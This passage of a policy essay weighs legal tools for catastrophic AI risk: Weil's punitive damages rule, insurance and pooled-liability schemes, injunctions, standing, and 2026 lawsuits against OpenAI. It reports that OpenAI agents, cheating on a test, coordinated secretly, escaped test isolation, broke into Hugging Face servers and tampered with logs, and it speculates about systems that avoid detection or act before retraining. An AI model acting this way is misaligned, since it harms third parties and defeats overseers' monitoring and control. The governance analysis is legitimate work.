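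Weil puts more hope in legislatures. A state could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness by statute, and he thinks that announcing the rule in advance might meet much of the constitutional concern about fair notice. The statute would not settle the problems of absent victims or the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages. A legislature could avoid the case law on punitive damages by making the charge a civil penalty owed to the state, though the constitutional ban on excessive fines would probably still limit its size. Weil suggests paying part of the punitive damages into an AI safety fund. This would not weaken the incentive, because the developer would still pay the same amount.

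### Accidents that never come, or never come to light

The rule does nothing if the first serious accident is the catastrophe, and it is weaker whenever smaller accidents might not come first. Suppose a system has a one-in-ten chance of causing a harm that reaches a court before it causes anything worse. A developer deciding whether to deploy it would then expect to pay a tenth of $2 billion in punitive damages, or $200 million, for a risk that costs everyone else $2 billion. To correct for this, the court would have to award $20 billion. This is Polinsky and Shavell's adjustment again, which Weil's worked example leaves out. The correction is also limited in practice, because if smaller accidents are rare enough, the required award would bankrupt the developer.

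Weil accepts the problem but thinks it is less serious than it looks, because the expectation of paying is enough to change developers' behavior. A clear statute could therefore work even if no developer ever paid under it. Filan replied that ten cases would be much better than one, because they would average out the differences between juries and make up for victims who do not sue.

They also disagreed about whether very capable systems would give warnings. Filan worried about a system that either behaves well or does something terrible and gets away with it. Weil answered that a system with narrow goals might not try to avoid being caught afterwards, and one with larger ambitions might act too early to prevent further training from changing its goals. Even if one system gave no warning, he argued, a similar one might. He acknowledged that nobody knows how often near misses would precede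 a catastrophe, and that dangers that gave no warning would require other policies. Yudkowsky and his critics have the same disagreement, which changing the law of damages cannot settle.

Developers might also learn to prevent the accidents that lead to lawsuits without making their systems much safer. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being useful once people aim at it. Weil worries about this, and step 4 is meant to guard against it. If a jury finds that a cheap fix for a small harm would have left the large danger in place, it adds little to the award, so the developer saves little by making such fixes.

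Step 4 does not help against concealment. The rule would raise what a developer saves by hiding the clinical trial's failure from $10 million to $2.01 billion. The developer would then have much more reason to delete logs, avoid investigating odd behavior, or pay the first few victims well in exchange for silence. Victims would find such an offer hard to refuse, since they could receive far more than they had lost without waiting for a court case. The rule would therefore work much better alongside a duty to keep records and report incidents that applies before anyone knows whether there will be a lawsuit.

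### Estimating a probability that nobody has measured

On the AXRP podcast, Weil gave the example of a system that might kill a million people, with a probability of one in 10,000, or wipe out humanity, with a probability of one in a million. If each life counts for $10 million, the first risk comes to $1 billion and the second to $80 billion. The award depends almost entirely on the probability of extinction, which has the least evidence behind it. If the jury thought extinction was ten times less likely, the total would fall from $81 billion to $9 billion, and the jury could not check either estimate against a record of past extinctions.

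He replies in part that jurors already put a monetary value on pain and suffering after hearing opposing experts, and that judges can overturn a verdict no reasonable jury could have reached. He says jurors' estimates don't need to be accurate, as long as they aren't consistently too high or too low.

Because a developer can't pay more than it has, though, jury errors tend to lower the amount it expects to pay. Suppose that the right award is $50 billion, that juries are equally likely to award $10 billion or $90 billion, and that the developer has $40 billion. The average award is right, but the developer pays either $10 billion or $40 billion, for an expected payment of $25 billion, half the right amount. Weil recognized that if a system had, say, a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, the award for a near miss would be too large to collect. The rule works best when the risk is small enough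 that a solvent company could pay the full award.

Weil's strongest reply is that regulators must also weigh the size of the danger against the cost of compliance, at least implicitly, when they decide how strict a rule should be. They have to do this before any system has failed, while a jury can study an actual failure. Regulators must also know which precautions work, whereas liability leaves that to the developers, who know their systems best. Strict liability even gives developers a reason to invent new precautions.

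This is persuasive against a regulator who has to approve or reject each model based on its estimated danger, but less so against simple safety rules. A legislator can see that a company should run its monitoring software during dangerous tests without knowing whether the chance of a catastrophe is one in 500 or one in 50,000, because the software is cheap compared with either risk. Weil replies that developers who expect to be liable would adopt such measures anyway. In July 2026 OpenAI already faced ordinary liability, yet its monitor was not running on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. However, the company did not face anything like the punitive damages Weil proposes.

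Punitive damages do not remove the winner's curse either, since a developer that wrongly thinks its system is harmless will not expect to pay them. Weil proposes compulsory insurance, which would make the developer persuade a more cautious insurer that the system is safe. He also wants legislatures to set out the liability rules early, because judges develop them case by case and might not finish before AI becomes dangerous.

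### Limits that Weil accepts

Weil calls liability the ideal centerpiece of AI regulation, but he lists several limits to what it can do. The first two are that a catastrophe may come without warning and that precautions against small harms may do little to prevent large ones. He sees no strong reason to expect either.

Developers could also reduce their liability by moving to countries with weaker liability laws, or rivals in those countries could overtake them. A treaty under which the United States and China enforced each other's court judgments would help, but Weil doubts that it is feasible. If a government took over the most powerful AI projects, private lawsuits would lose much of their force, as would most forms of regulation. Even a developer liable for the theft of its model might be unable to keep out another country's intelligence service, so Weil accepts some security rules and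 direct government help.

Some harms have no suitable plaintiff or defendant. Weil agrees with van der Merwe and colleagues that damage to elections is one. He also describes a scenario where Meta publishes a model, Chinese developers learn from it and catch up, OpenAI feels pressure to hurry, and OpenAI's next system hurts people. No court would hold Meta liable for those injuries, so he thinks published models may need direct regulation.

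### The Hugging Face breach under Weil's rule

The July 2026 attack is close to the kind of case Weil had in mind. The harm was limited, and the law already gives Hugging Face a claim. California's computer crime statute lets the owner of a computer recover the cost of finding out what an intruder changed, and allows punitive damages if the owner proves malice, fraud or oppression.

Suppose Hugging Face spent $5 million (an invented figure) investigating the attack, replacing credentials and rebuilding servers. The table shows what Weil's rule would add for different chances of a $1 trillion catastrophe if the jury made no reduction under step 4.

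| Chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe | Addition to the award | Ratio to a $5 million loss | Within 9 to 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $1 million | 0.2 to 1 | Yes |
| 1 in 100,000 | $10 million | 2 to 1 | Yes |
| 1 in 10,000 | $100 million | 20 to 1 | No |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1 billion | 200 to 1 | No |
| 1 in 500 (Weil's example) | $2 billion | 400 to 1 | No |

OpenAI's lawyers could argue for the top row. The agents were trying to cheat on a test, and there is no sign that taking control of anything was a goal in itself. Hugging Face noticed them, and OpenAI could shut them down. A system that pursues only a high score may be incapable of planning a catastrophe. Weil accepts that a developer might have risked little if it could show it had been very confident of this, but he doubts that many developers could show that.

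Hugging Face's lawyers could point out that the agents coordinated in secret, got past the barriers around the test and tampered with logs. They could also quote OpenAI, which has called the attack evidence that capable agents can take dangerous actions without human direction (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). Both sides could find respectable experts, whose estimates of the chance of catastrophe might well differ by a factor of a thousand. The law would then matter as much as the estimate, because if punitive damages were limited to nine times compensatory damages, Hugging Face could collect at most $45 million of them, which corresponds to a chance of about one in 22,000.

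Step 4 is much easier to satisfy. Better isolation of the test, an active monitor and a rule to stop after a serious alert would each have made the break-in less likely, and each would also help to contain a more dangerous system. Few small accidents are likely to call for precautions that overlap more with those against loss of control.

Recklessness is harder to show. Under California law, a plaintiff seeking punitive damages from a company must normally show, by clear and convincing evidence, that an officer, director or managing agent acted with malice or approved of it. Malice includes conscious disregard of other people's safety. The warnings that OpenAI staff received in May and June would help Hugging Face here, but different people seem to have known different things, so a jury might find carelessness without finding that anyone senior understood the danger and ignored it.

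The main obstacle was that the victim did not want to sue. California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) reports that Hugging Face indicated it would not take legal action. In September, Nvidia announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face. Nvidia sells chips to the AI industry, so it has a commercial reason to avoid a fight with OpenAI, though Hugging Face may have had other reasons not to sue. Under Weil's rule, the chance of a large award might have changed Hugging Face's mind. It might equally have led to a generous private settlement, in which case no jury would have made an estimate.

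### The lawsuits over the breach

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on September 29, 2026. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, said he decided it was important for "somebody" to sue after Hugging Face declined to. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) quotes the group's central argument, that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents".

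LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer crime statute, though it does not claim that it was hacked itself. It is suing under the state's unfair competition law, which lets private parties sue over a business's unlawful acts if they have lost money or property. According to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*, the group says it had to divert resources from its normal work to educate regulators and the public about the attack. In 2023, California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association that had spent staff time opposing an insurer's policy. LASST's spending on the lawsuit itself would not count as a loss.

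Punto Informatico's *Attacco contro Hugging Face* reports that LASST wants an injunction and its legal costs but no damages. Private plaintiffs cannot get damages under the unfair competition law. The case could still produce evidence about recklessness, since LASST alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were running amok (Atkins 2026, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). The court may also have to decide whether a company "intentionally" accesses a computer when its agents do so against its wishes. OpenAI says the lawsuit is completely without merit. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

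California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a second suit in the same court on November 16. He accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about the safety of its testing and of creating a public nuisance, which in California means something harmful that affects a community or a considerable number of people. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments". Weil gives a similar reason for wanting developers to bear the risks they create. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the state was singling the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

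The nuisance claim comes closer to Weil's proposal than anything in LASST's suit, because the state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value. The state can make that argument without having suffered the break-in itself, but it does not ask for money in proportion to the potential harm. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, it wants court orders, the return of money or property, the surrender of profits and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. As of mid-November, no court had ruled on the claims.

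According to the complaint, OpenAI reported losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 violations, the two OpenAI entities the state is suing would together owe $400,000 in penalties. Weil's rule would produce the same sum if the chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe had been one in 2.5 million. The court could reach a far larger figure by counting violations differently, for example by the number of people OpenAI misled, but that number is unrelated to how close the agents came to causing greater harm.

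## Insurance, pooled liability and the state as last payer

Weil's punitive damages would reach a developer only after an accident and a trial. Insurance charges for danger earlier. The developer pays a premium every year whether or not anything goes wrong, and the insurer pays any damages up to an agreed limit. For a catastrophe that would use up the whole policy, the price is roughly

annual premium = p(x) × C + the insurer's costs and profit

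where p(x) is the chance of the catastrophe, as in Shavell's model but per year, and C is the cover, meaning the most the insurer will pay. If the chance is 1% and the cover is $2 billion, the insurer expects to pay out $20 million a year on average. A precaution that halves the chance should cut the premium by about $10 million, so the developer gains from it well before any lawsuit.

A developer's saving on premiums depends on the size of its cover, not the size of the possible harm. Even with $20 billion of cover, halving the chance of a catastrophe saves only $100 million a year. At that rate, the $5 billion precaution in the earlier example would take fifty years to pay for itself, although it prevents $50 billion of expected harm. Some schemes therefore bring in other payers, such as rival developers or the state.

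| Scheme | Who pays before any harm | Who pays after it | Where the money runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory insurance | The developer, through premiums | The insurer, then the developer | The policy limit, probably $20 billion at most |
| Mutual insurer | Its member developers, through premiums | The mutual, then the developer | The mutual's funds |
| American nuclear scheme | Reactor operators, through premiums on the first $500 million of cover | Insurers, then every operator | About $16 billion |
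| Shared residual liability | Nobody | The responsible developer, then its rivals | The developers' combined assets |
| State as insurer of last resort | The developer, through a fee for each training run | The state | Whatever the state can raise |

### What insurers will cover now

Brokers cited by Trout (2025) in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* say that ordinary business insurance probably covers most of the AI losses seen so far, such as copyright claims. But the same policies almost always exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and they cap the payment for any one claim. Trout concludes that catastrophic AI risks are largely uninsured.

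Insurers are starting to exclude smaller AI losses too. *The coverage gap*, in the newsletter aicentral, reports that AIG, WR Berkley and Great American asked state regulators for permission to leave AI claims out of standard liability policies, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to do so. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes the standard wording that most American commercial insurers use, published forms for excluding generative AI.

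Insurers worry less about one large claim than about many at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from a single company. They cannot price the risk that a fault in a widely used model leads thousands of companies to claim in the same week, because insurance relies on most customers not claiming at the same time.

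A few insurers sell AI-specific policies, but these offer limited cover. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that Munich Re covers up to $50 million for errors by AI models. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says the biggest AI companies would gladly buy billions of dollars of cover, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth".

Trout used other industries to estimate the upper limit on coverage. The largest single policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, seem to be in the low billions, and a company that combines several policies can get at most about $20 billion, twice Weil's figure. All American property and casualty insurers together have about $1.1 trillion in surplus, the money they hold beyond what they expect to pay in claims. A $10 trillion pandemic would cost roughly nine times that.

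### When insurers make an activity safer

Insurance can make companies less careful because somebody else will pay for their mistakes, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurers counter it by charging riskier customers more, making customers pay part of each loss, inspecting them, and refusing to cover those who ignore safety conditions. Insurance reduces harm if these measures prevent more harm than moral hazard causes, and otherwise only spreads the cost.

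Trout collected examples of both. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, employs nuclear engineers to inspect power plants and adjusts premiums based on what they find. Car insurers paid for crash tests and lobbied to make airbags compulsory. One American study found that drivers who let their insurer monitor them in exchange for a possible discount became 30% safer. Insurance against rare, large pollution accidents, such as leaks from storage tanks, seems to make them less common, while insurance against small, frequent pollution sometimes seems to increase it.

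The failures all arise because a liability insurer loses money when its customer has to pay, not when its customer does harm. Some insurers that cover employers against discrimination claims have focused on teaching them to avoid lawsuits. Some cyber insurers have hired lawyers who bury damaging information. Trout thinks such tactics are less useful under strict liability, because a company gains less from hiding its carelessness. Under negligence, an insurer that covers a whole industry may even prefer low safety standards, because courts tend to judge each company against its competitors.

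According to Trout, insurers work hardest to prevent losses when they specialize in one industry and have a few customers with very large policies. A single claim could ruin such an insurer, so it cannot wait to see how many accidents happen. Mutual insurers, which their customers own, are particularly good at preventing losses because members pay for one another's accidents and can put pressure on careless members. A captive insurer, which belongs to the one company it insures, does little to correct its owner's judgment.

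Insurers also can't price a danger they haven't thought of. Two large cyberattacks in 2017 cost insurers about $3 billion in total, yet American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of that year's premiums in claims. The September 11 attacks and the business closures of the COVID-19 pandemic, by contrast, caught insurers unprepared and led to ruinous losses. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) notes that the US government already requires insurers to price imaginary terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks.

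Trout looked only briefly at the empirical studies and did not estimate how large these effects are. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance startup, but says in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) that he finished the research before he joined and that the company did not fund it.

### Compulsory cover and a mutual insurer

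A company that could never pay for a catastrophe has little reason to insure against one, so most proposals make insurance compulsory. Weil would require more cover for models with more dangerous capabilities. For example, a model that can break into computers without help would need a larger policy than one that only summarizes documents. If no insurer would sell the policy, the developer could not lawfully go ahead, so insurers would decide which models were too dangerous. But someone has to measure the capabilities and decide how much cover each requires. The cover required for the most capable models could exceed what any insurer offers, which would effectively ban them.

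Trout wants a narrower rule that would require only the few frontier developers to insure, and only against specific catastrophic risks. Each would need at least about $2 billion of cover, and cover from captive insurers would not count. He thinks a broader rule requiring about $100 million of cover for all kinds of AI harm would achieve little, because insurers would exclude the catastrophes and the largest companies would insure themselves.

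Insurers told Trout that a few of them might cover several hundred million dollars, for a yearly premium of perhaps 6 to 10% of the limit. At 8%, $300 million of cover would cost $24 million a year. He expects the market to fail much beyond $500 million. He would therefore encourage developers to set up their own mutual insurer, and threaten to make insurance companies provide the cover jointly if the developers did not.

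Trout expects most of the benefit of his rule to come from having a specialist whose job is to think about disasters that optimistic founders neglect. A single insurer could also pay for safety research that developers don't want to fund alone because their rivals would benefit too. Trout does not claim that the rule would make rich developers pay much more of the damage. He thinks companies like Google and Microsoft could already pay $20 billion, while smaller developers might go bankrupt.

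In September 2026, Trout, Kvist and Dattani argued for a mutual insurer in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, published in the online journal Lawfare. They object that most lawsuits end in settlements drafted by lawyers, without any expert investigation of what went wrong. The mutual would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents and pool money for research. Kvist co-founded Trout's employer.

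One historical model for insuring AI developers is the fire insurer that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752. Trout, Dattani and Kvist recount in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that it encouraged people to build in brick and helped to improve firefighters' equipment. But a fire insurer can collect from many homeowners and pay for the few whose houses burn down. A mutual insurer with five or six AI developers as members has hardly anyone to spread a loss across, and the same event might bankrupt several of them. Because the members compete, they may also be reluctant to share details of their failures, or they may agree to be lenient with one another.

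Compulsory insurance also does not settle how strict the underlying liability should be. In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld (2026) warns that strict liability for companies selling AI could leave the people it protects worse off. Many injured people already have health insurance. If the company's insurer must also cover their injuries, customers pay for the same protection twice, once in their own premiums and again in higher prices. If strict liability prevented $20 of injuries per customer a year but added $30 to the price, each customer would lose $10 even though the product was safer.

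This objection is serious for everyday injuries but matters less for catastrophes, where there is little insurance to duplicate and many victims would never have bought anything from the developer.

### The nuclear precedent

The United States has tried a version of these ideas since 1957, when Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act to get private companies to build nuclear power plants. Insurers would not cover the worst accidents, and few companies would build plants without that cover.

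Current Nuclear Regulatory Commission rules require the operator of a large plant to buy $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country owes up to about $166 million for each of its reactors, in instalments of about $25 million a year. With roughly 95 reactors in the scheme, the two layers total about $16 billion. The Price-Anderson Act limits liability to that sum, and Congress has promised to consider further compensation if it is not enough. The act now runs until the end of 2065.

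Operators pay for the first layer in advance. They may never have to pay for the second, but the possibility gives each of them a reason to care how the others run their plants. The blogger aashishreddy says this incentive helped create the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which operators inspect one another's plants. The sociologist Joseph Rees, in his 1994 book on the institute, gives more weight to the fear that another accident would turn the public against every plant. The institute was founded in 1979, shortly after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, so both explanations are plausible.

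Insurers paid about $71 million for the Three Mile Island accident, well within the first layer, and operators have never had to contribute to the second. The scheme has therefore never had to cover an accident of the size that worried Congress. Japan's government has put the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster at more than 20 trillion yen (well over $100 billion), many times what the American scheme could pay.

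Trout draws on this precedent for AI. He would make developers strictly and exclusively liable, so that claimants and insurers know who is responsible. He accepts that limiting liability weakens the incentive to be careful, but thinks the effect is small if the limit is high, because companies would probably not take much more care beyond a certain level of damages.

Weil rejects the nuclear model for AI, and a cap would undo much of what his punitive damages are meant to achieve. Under a $16 billion cap, the $5 billion precaution in the earlier example would be worth only $80 million to the developer (0.5% of $16 billion), not $2.5 billion. Trout's reply assumes that liability above some high figure hardly changes what developers do, which nobody has tested for AI. The nuclear record does not settle the matter either, since reactor operators also need a license and work under government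 inspectors. A cap on damages does less harm when a regulator already decides which precautions a company must take.

Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, propose addressing the shortage of insurance with catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes. Investors put up money in advance and earn high interest, but lose some or all of the money if a specified disaster happens. The money is set aside from the start, so it is available even if the developer does not survive. But payouts are limited to what investors are willing to risk, and the existing market for such bonds is worth tens of billions of dollars, not trillions.

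### Making rival developers pay the rest

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025), then a law student, extends the second nuclear layer by proposing that when a frontier developer causes a catastrophe and cannot pay for all of it, the other developers must cover the rest. He models this on state guaranty associations, through which American insurers pay the claims of a bankrupt insurer.

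Each developer's share would depend on its riskiness, estimated from factors such as its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. Payments would normally start only when the responsible developer ran out of money, so that it could not pass on costs it was able to bear itself. Friedman would allow exceptions, for instance if bankruptcy would hand important technology to a more reckless company. The payments could then be loans to the developer.

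Suppose five developers have $500 billion each and one of them risks a $10 trillion catastrophe. Pooled liability does not change that developer's own incentive, because it can still lose only $500 billion, but its four rivals would lose everything too. A $5 billion precaution that is worth $2.5 billion to each developer is worth $12.5 billion to all five, so together they would gain by buying it. The scheme works only if the rivals can find out what the developer is doing and agree on who pays, since each would prefer that the others pay. Friedman suggests audits and safety agreements between the companies, with an exemption from competition law if necessary.

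Even then, the five companies have $2.5 trillion between them, which would cover a quarter of the damage. Much of that would disappear if a catastrophe led governments to shut down the industry or investors to pull out. Developers in other countries might not take part. Friedman also acknowledges that the scheme depends on courts first holding somebody liable. The rivals would therefore owe nothing if the catastrophe left no working court.

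### The state as insurer of last resort

Trout's most ambitious proposal, in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), is for the government to cover the disasters that private insurers will not and charge developers for it in advance, without needing a court. Any developer whose model exceeded a threshold of computing power, adjusted for improvements in algorithms, would pay a fee for each training run. A government agency would estimate how bad various disasters would be, and in regular surveys, experts, including the developers' own, would estimate how likely they are.

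If the fee equals the expected harm, the fee for a 1% chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe is $100 billion. The $5 billion precaution would reduce the fee by $50 billion, so any developer able to pay the fee would buy it, however small its assets are compared with the harm. A developer would abandon a model worth only $20 billion to it, since the remaining fee would be $50 billion. Both results hold even if no victim sues, there is no near miss and the developer would not survive the disaster.

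Experts may lie or answer carelessly, and developers have an obvious reason to call their models safe. Trout would pay respondents using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which the economist Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. An answer earns more if it turns out to be more common than people predicted. In simplified form,

score = ln(actual share ÷ predicted share)

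Suppose 30% of experts say that a certain disaster has more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening, when the experts had predicted, on average, that 15% would say so. Each of the 30% scores ln(30 ÷ 15), or about 0.69. Each of the 70% who said no scores ln(70 ÷ 85), or about −0.19, because the average prediction for that answer was 85%. People who hold a view tend to expect it to be more common than others do, so an expert who believes the others are answering honestly can expect to earn the most by answering honestly too. Trout would also ignore a developer's own answers when setting that developer's fee, fine developers that collude, and make sure that most respondents had no stake in the result.

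He argues that the fee gives developers a clearer signal than Weil's punitive damages, which might make good lawyers seem a less risky investment than improving safety.

But his fee has a similar weakness. He criticizes the fees that the government once charged nuclear operators for its backing because they depended only on a plant's maximum power output, which gave operators no reason to run it more carefully. Yet he recommends basing the AI fee on computing power, and his sample survey question asks about the danger of any AI trained with a given amount of it. Unless the survey also asked about individual developers, a careful developer would pay the same as a reckless one with an equally large model. Both would have a reason to train smaller models, but neither would save much by making its model safer.

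Trout would spend some of the revenue on safety research that developers choose. The government would top up their contributions so that a project's total budget is the square of the sum of the square roots of what each developer gave. If four developers give $1 million each, the project gets $16 million, but if one developer gives $4 million alone, the project gets $4 million. Research that several companies find useful would therefore get a larger subsidy.

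State backing also raises the question of why taxpayers should insure private companies. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, notes that governments have done this for vaccines and nuclear power, where they could point to a public benefit. Tran considers the case less clear for AI, and also stresses that AI harm crosses borders. If an engineered pathogen killed people in forty countries, an American fund might pay only American families, even though the danger came from an American company.

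The fee is hardest to set for human extinction. By Weil's arithmetic, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would add about $80 billion to the fee for a single training run, and a one-in-a-thousand chance would add about $80 trillion, most of the world's yearly output. Friedman cites a 2023 survey in which the median AI expert put the chance that AI causes an extinction-level event at 5%, and a tenth of the experts put it at 25% or more. The survey didn't ask about single training runs, but if one that did got similar answers, the fee would probably amount to a ban.

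Trout gives several reasons for governments to run such a scheme. One is that they end up paying for large disasters anyway, so they should collect some of the money beforehand. He adds in a footnote that this reason does not apply to existential risks, because governments are judgment-proof against those too. After human extinction there would be no treasury to pay. For these risks, the fee would be a tax meant only to make developers more careful or stop them from training the model. For that to work, officials would need the power to block training runs by developers that had not paid.

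## Court orders that stop a danger before harm occurs

Courts can already block a dangerous activity by injunction, without a new agency or fee. A company that disobeys an injunction risks fines for contempt of court, and its executives risk jail. Unlike damages, an injunction does not depend on the developer being able to pay or on a claimant surviving. But the plaintiff has to persuade a judge beforehand that the harm is coming.

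### The test for an early order

A trial can be years away, so a plaintiff who fears something sooner asks for a preliminary injunction. The US Supreme Court set out the test for federal courts in *Winter v. NRDC* (2008). The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, wanted to restrict the Navy's use of sonar in training off Southern California because the noise can injure whales. The Court held that a plaintiff must show four things:

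1. It is likely to win the case.
2. It is likely to suffer irreparable harm before then if the judge does nothing.
3. The balance of hardship between the two sides favors an order.
4. An order would serve the public interest.

The lower courts had accepted a "possibility" of irreparable harm, which the majority called too lenient. The Navy said that nobody had documented an injury to a marine mammal in forty years of sonar training in those waters. Justice Ginsburg, dissenting, pointed out that the Navy's own assessment predicted 564 injuries. The majority ruled for the Navy mainly because it thought realistic training mattered more than any harm to the whales.

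Irreparable harm is part of the test because the judge has to decide before hearing all the evidence and may be wrong. If money can repair the plaintiff's loss, the judge can safely wait and award damages after the trial. Judge Richard Posner put the reasoning into a formula in *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986). A judge should grant the order if

P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

where P is the chance that the plaintiff would win at trial, Hp is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the judge refuses, and Hd is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the judge grants the order.

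Suppose a plaintiff has a 25% chance of winning at trial, a pause until then would cost the developer $20 billion, and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. The developer's cost, multiplied by the 75% chance that the plaintiff loses, is $15 billion. If the chance of a catastrophe before trial is one in 1,000, the expected harm without a pause is $10 billion. Multiplied by the plaintiff's 25% chance of winning, that is $2.5 billion, so the judge should refuse the order. If the chance of a catastrophe is one in 100, the same calculation gives $25 billion, and the judge should grant the order.

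Under *Winter*, a federal judge would refuse a preliminary injunction against a harm with a 1% chance of happening, because that harm is not likely, however large it would be. Some appeals courts still let a strong showing on one part of the test offset a weaker one on another. But the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, decided in 2011 that irreparable harm must be likely in every case.

A plaintiff could rely on a smaller and more probable harm instead, such as another break-in like the one at Hugging Face. The test would be easier to meet, but the order would be narrower, because an injunction should not burden the defendant more than preventing the harm requires. A judge who expected more break-ins might order OpenAI to isolate its tests properly, but would have little reason to stop it from training models.

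### Who may sue over a risk

Federal courts hear a case only if the plaintiff has standing, which requires an injury that has happened or is about to happen. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights workers feared that American intelligence agencies would intercept their conversations with people abroad. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending", though a footnote acknowledged that it had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk". The plaintiffs were guessing about whom the government would target, which law it would use, and whether the interception would succeed. Some had paid to fly overseas and talk in person, but the majority said that people cannot create standing by spending money to avoid a speculative harm.

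Somebody who sued over a future engineered pandemic would have to rely on a similar chain of events. A criminal would have to get past a model's safeguards, make the pathogen and release it, and the disease would have to reach the plaintiff.

In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court said that a person at risk of future harm may seek an order to prevent it if the risk is "sufficiently imminent and substantial", but cannot collect damages for the risk alone. The case concerned 8,185 people whom a credit agency had wrongly flagged as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The agency had sent the reports of 1,853 of them to businesses and kept the other 6,332 false alerts in its files. Under this rule, people whom a near miss only endangered could not claim the punitive damages that Weil proposes in federal court. Someone injured in the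 accident would have to sue.

In 2008, Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued the American government in a federal court in Hawaii to halt work on the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. A federal appeals court ruled in 2010 that Wagner's fear was too speculative to give him standing, and added that the American government did not control the European laboratory. Physicists had good reasons to think the collider was safe, but the ruling did not depend on those reasons, so a better-founded fear might have failed in the same way.

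Evidence about how a harm would happen can determine whether someone may sue before it occurs. In *Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010), the Supreme Court let alfalfa farmers sue over a genetically modified variety before it had contaminated their crops. They had shown that bees could carry its pollen for miles, and they already had to pay for testing. A company whose servers resembled those that OpenAI's agents broke into could offer similar evidence about the next attack.

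State courts can set their own standing rules, which may be one reason nonprofits have sued there. On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Hayes reports in *Nonprofits Allege OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic Can't Control Their AI* that the groups say they had to divert staff and money from other projects to deal with "near-daily crises". California's Supreme Court has accepted a claim of that kind, as described earlier, but the US Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that a group cannot gain standing in federal court by spending money to oppose a defendant.

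### Nuisances that have not begun

Under the doctrine of anticipatory nuisance, a court can stop a building or activity before it begins if it would seriously interfere with other people's health or property. Courts usually require near certainty of serious interference, because otherwise neighbors could block any unpopular building.

In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), a company with a state permit was burying toxic waste above an abandoned coal mine in Illinois. Experts testified that the mine might collapse and let chemicals escape. The state's supreme court upheld an order to close the site and remove the waste, reasoning that the harm was highly probable and that the court did not have to wait for it to happen. Justice Ryan agreed with the result but thought a lower probability should be enough when the possible harm is severe. His view is close to Posner's formula and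 would suit catastrophic AI risks better than *Winter* does.

Ryan's approach still requires someone to estimate the probability of harm. In *Wilsonville*, experts could examine the soil and the mine. The trial took 104 days, and the state's highest court ruled four years after the village sued.

### Florida's case against OpenAI

Florida has asked a court for the broadest order against a single developer so far, in a lawsuit that grew out of a shooting. In April 2025, a gunman killed two people and shot six others at Florida State University, and prosecutors later read the accused man's conversations with ChatGPT. On June 1, 2026, the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued five OpenAI companies and chief executive Sam Altman in Highlands County. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* describes ten counts, including unfair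 trade practices, negligence, strict liability and public nuisance. The state sought civil penalties and limits on the data OpenAI collects from children, among other changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026).

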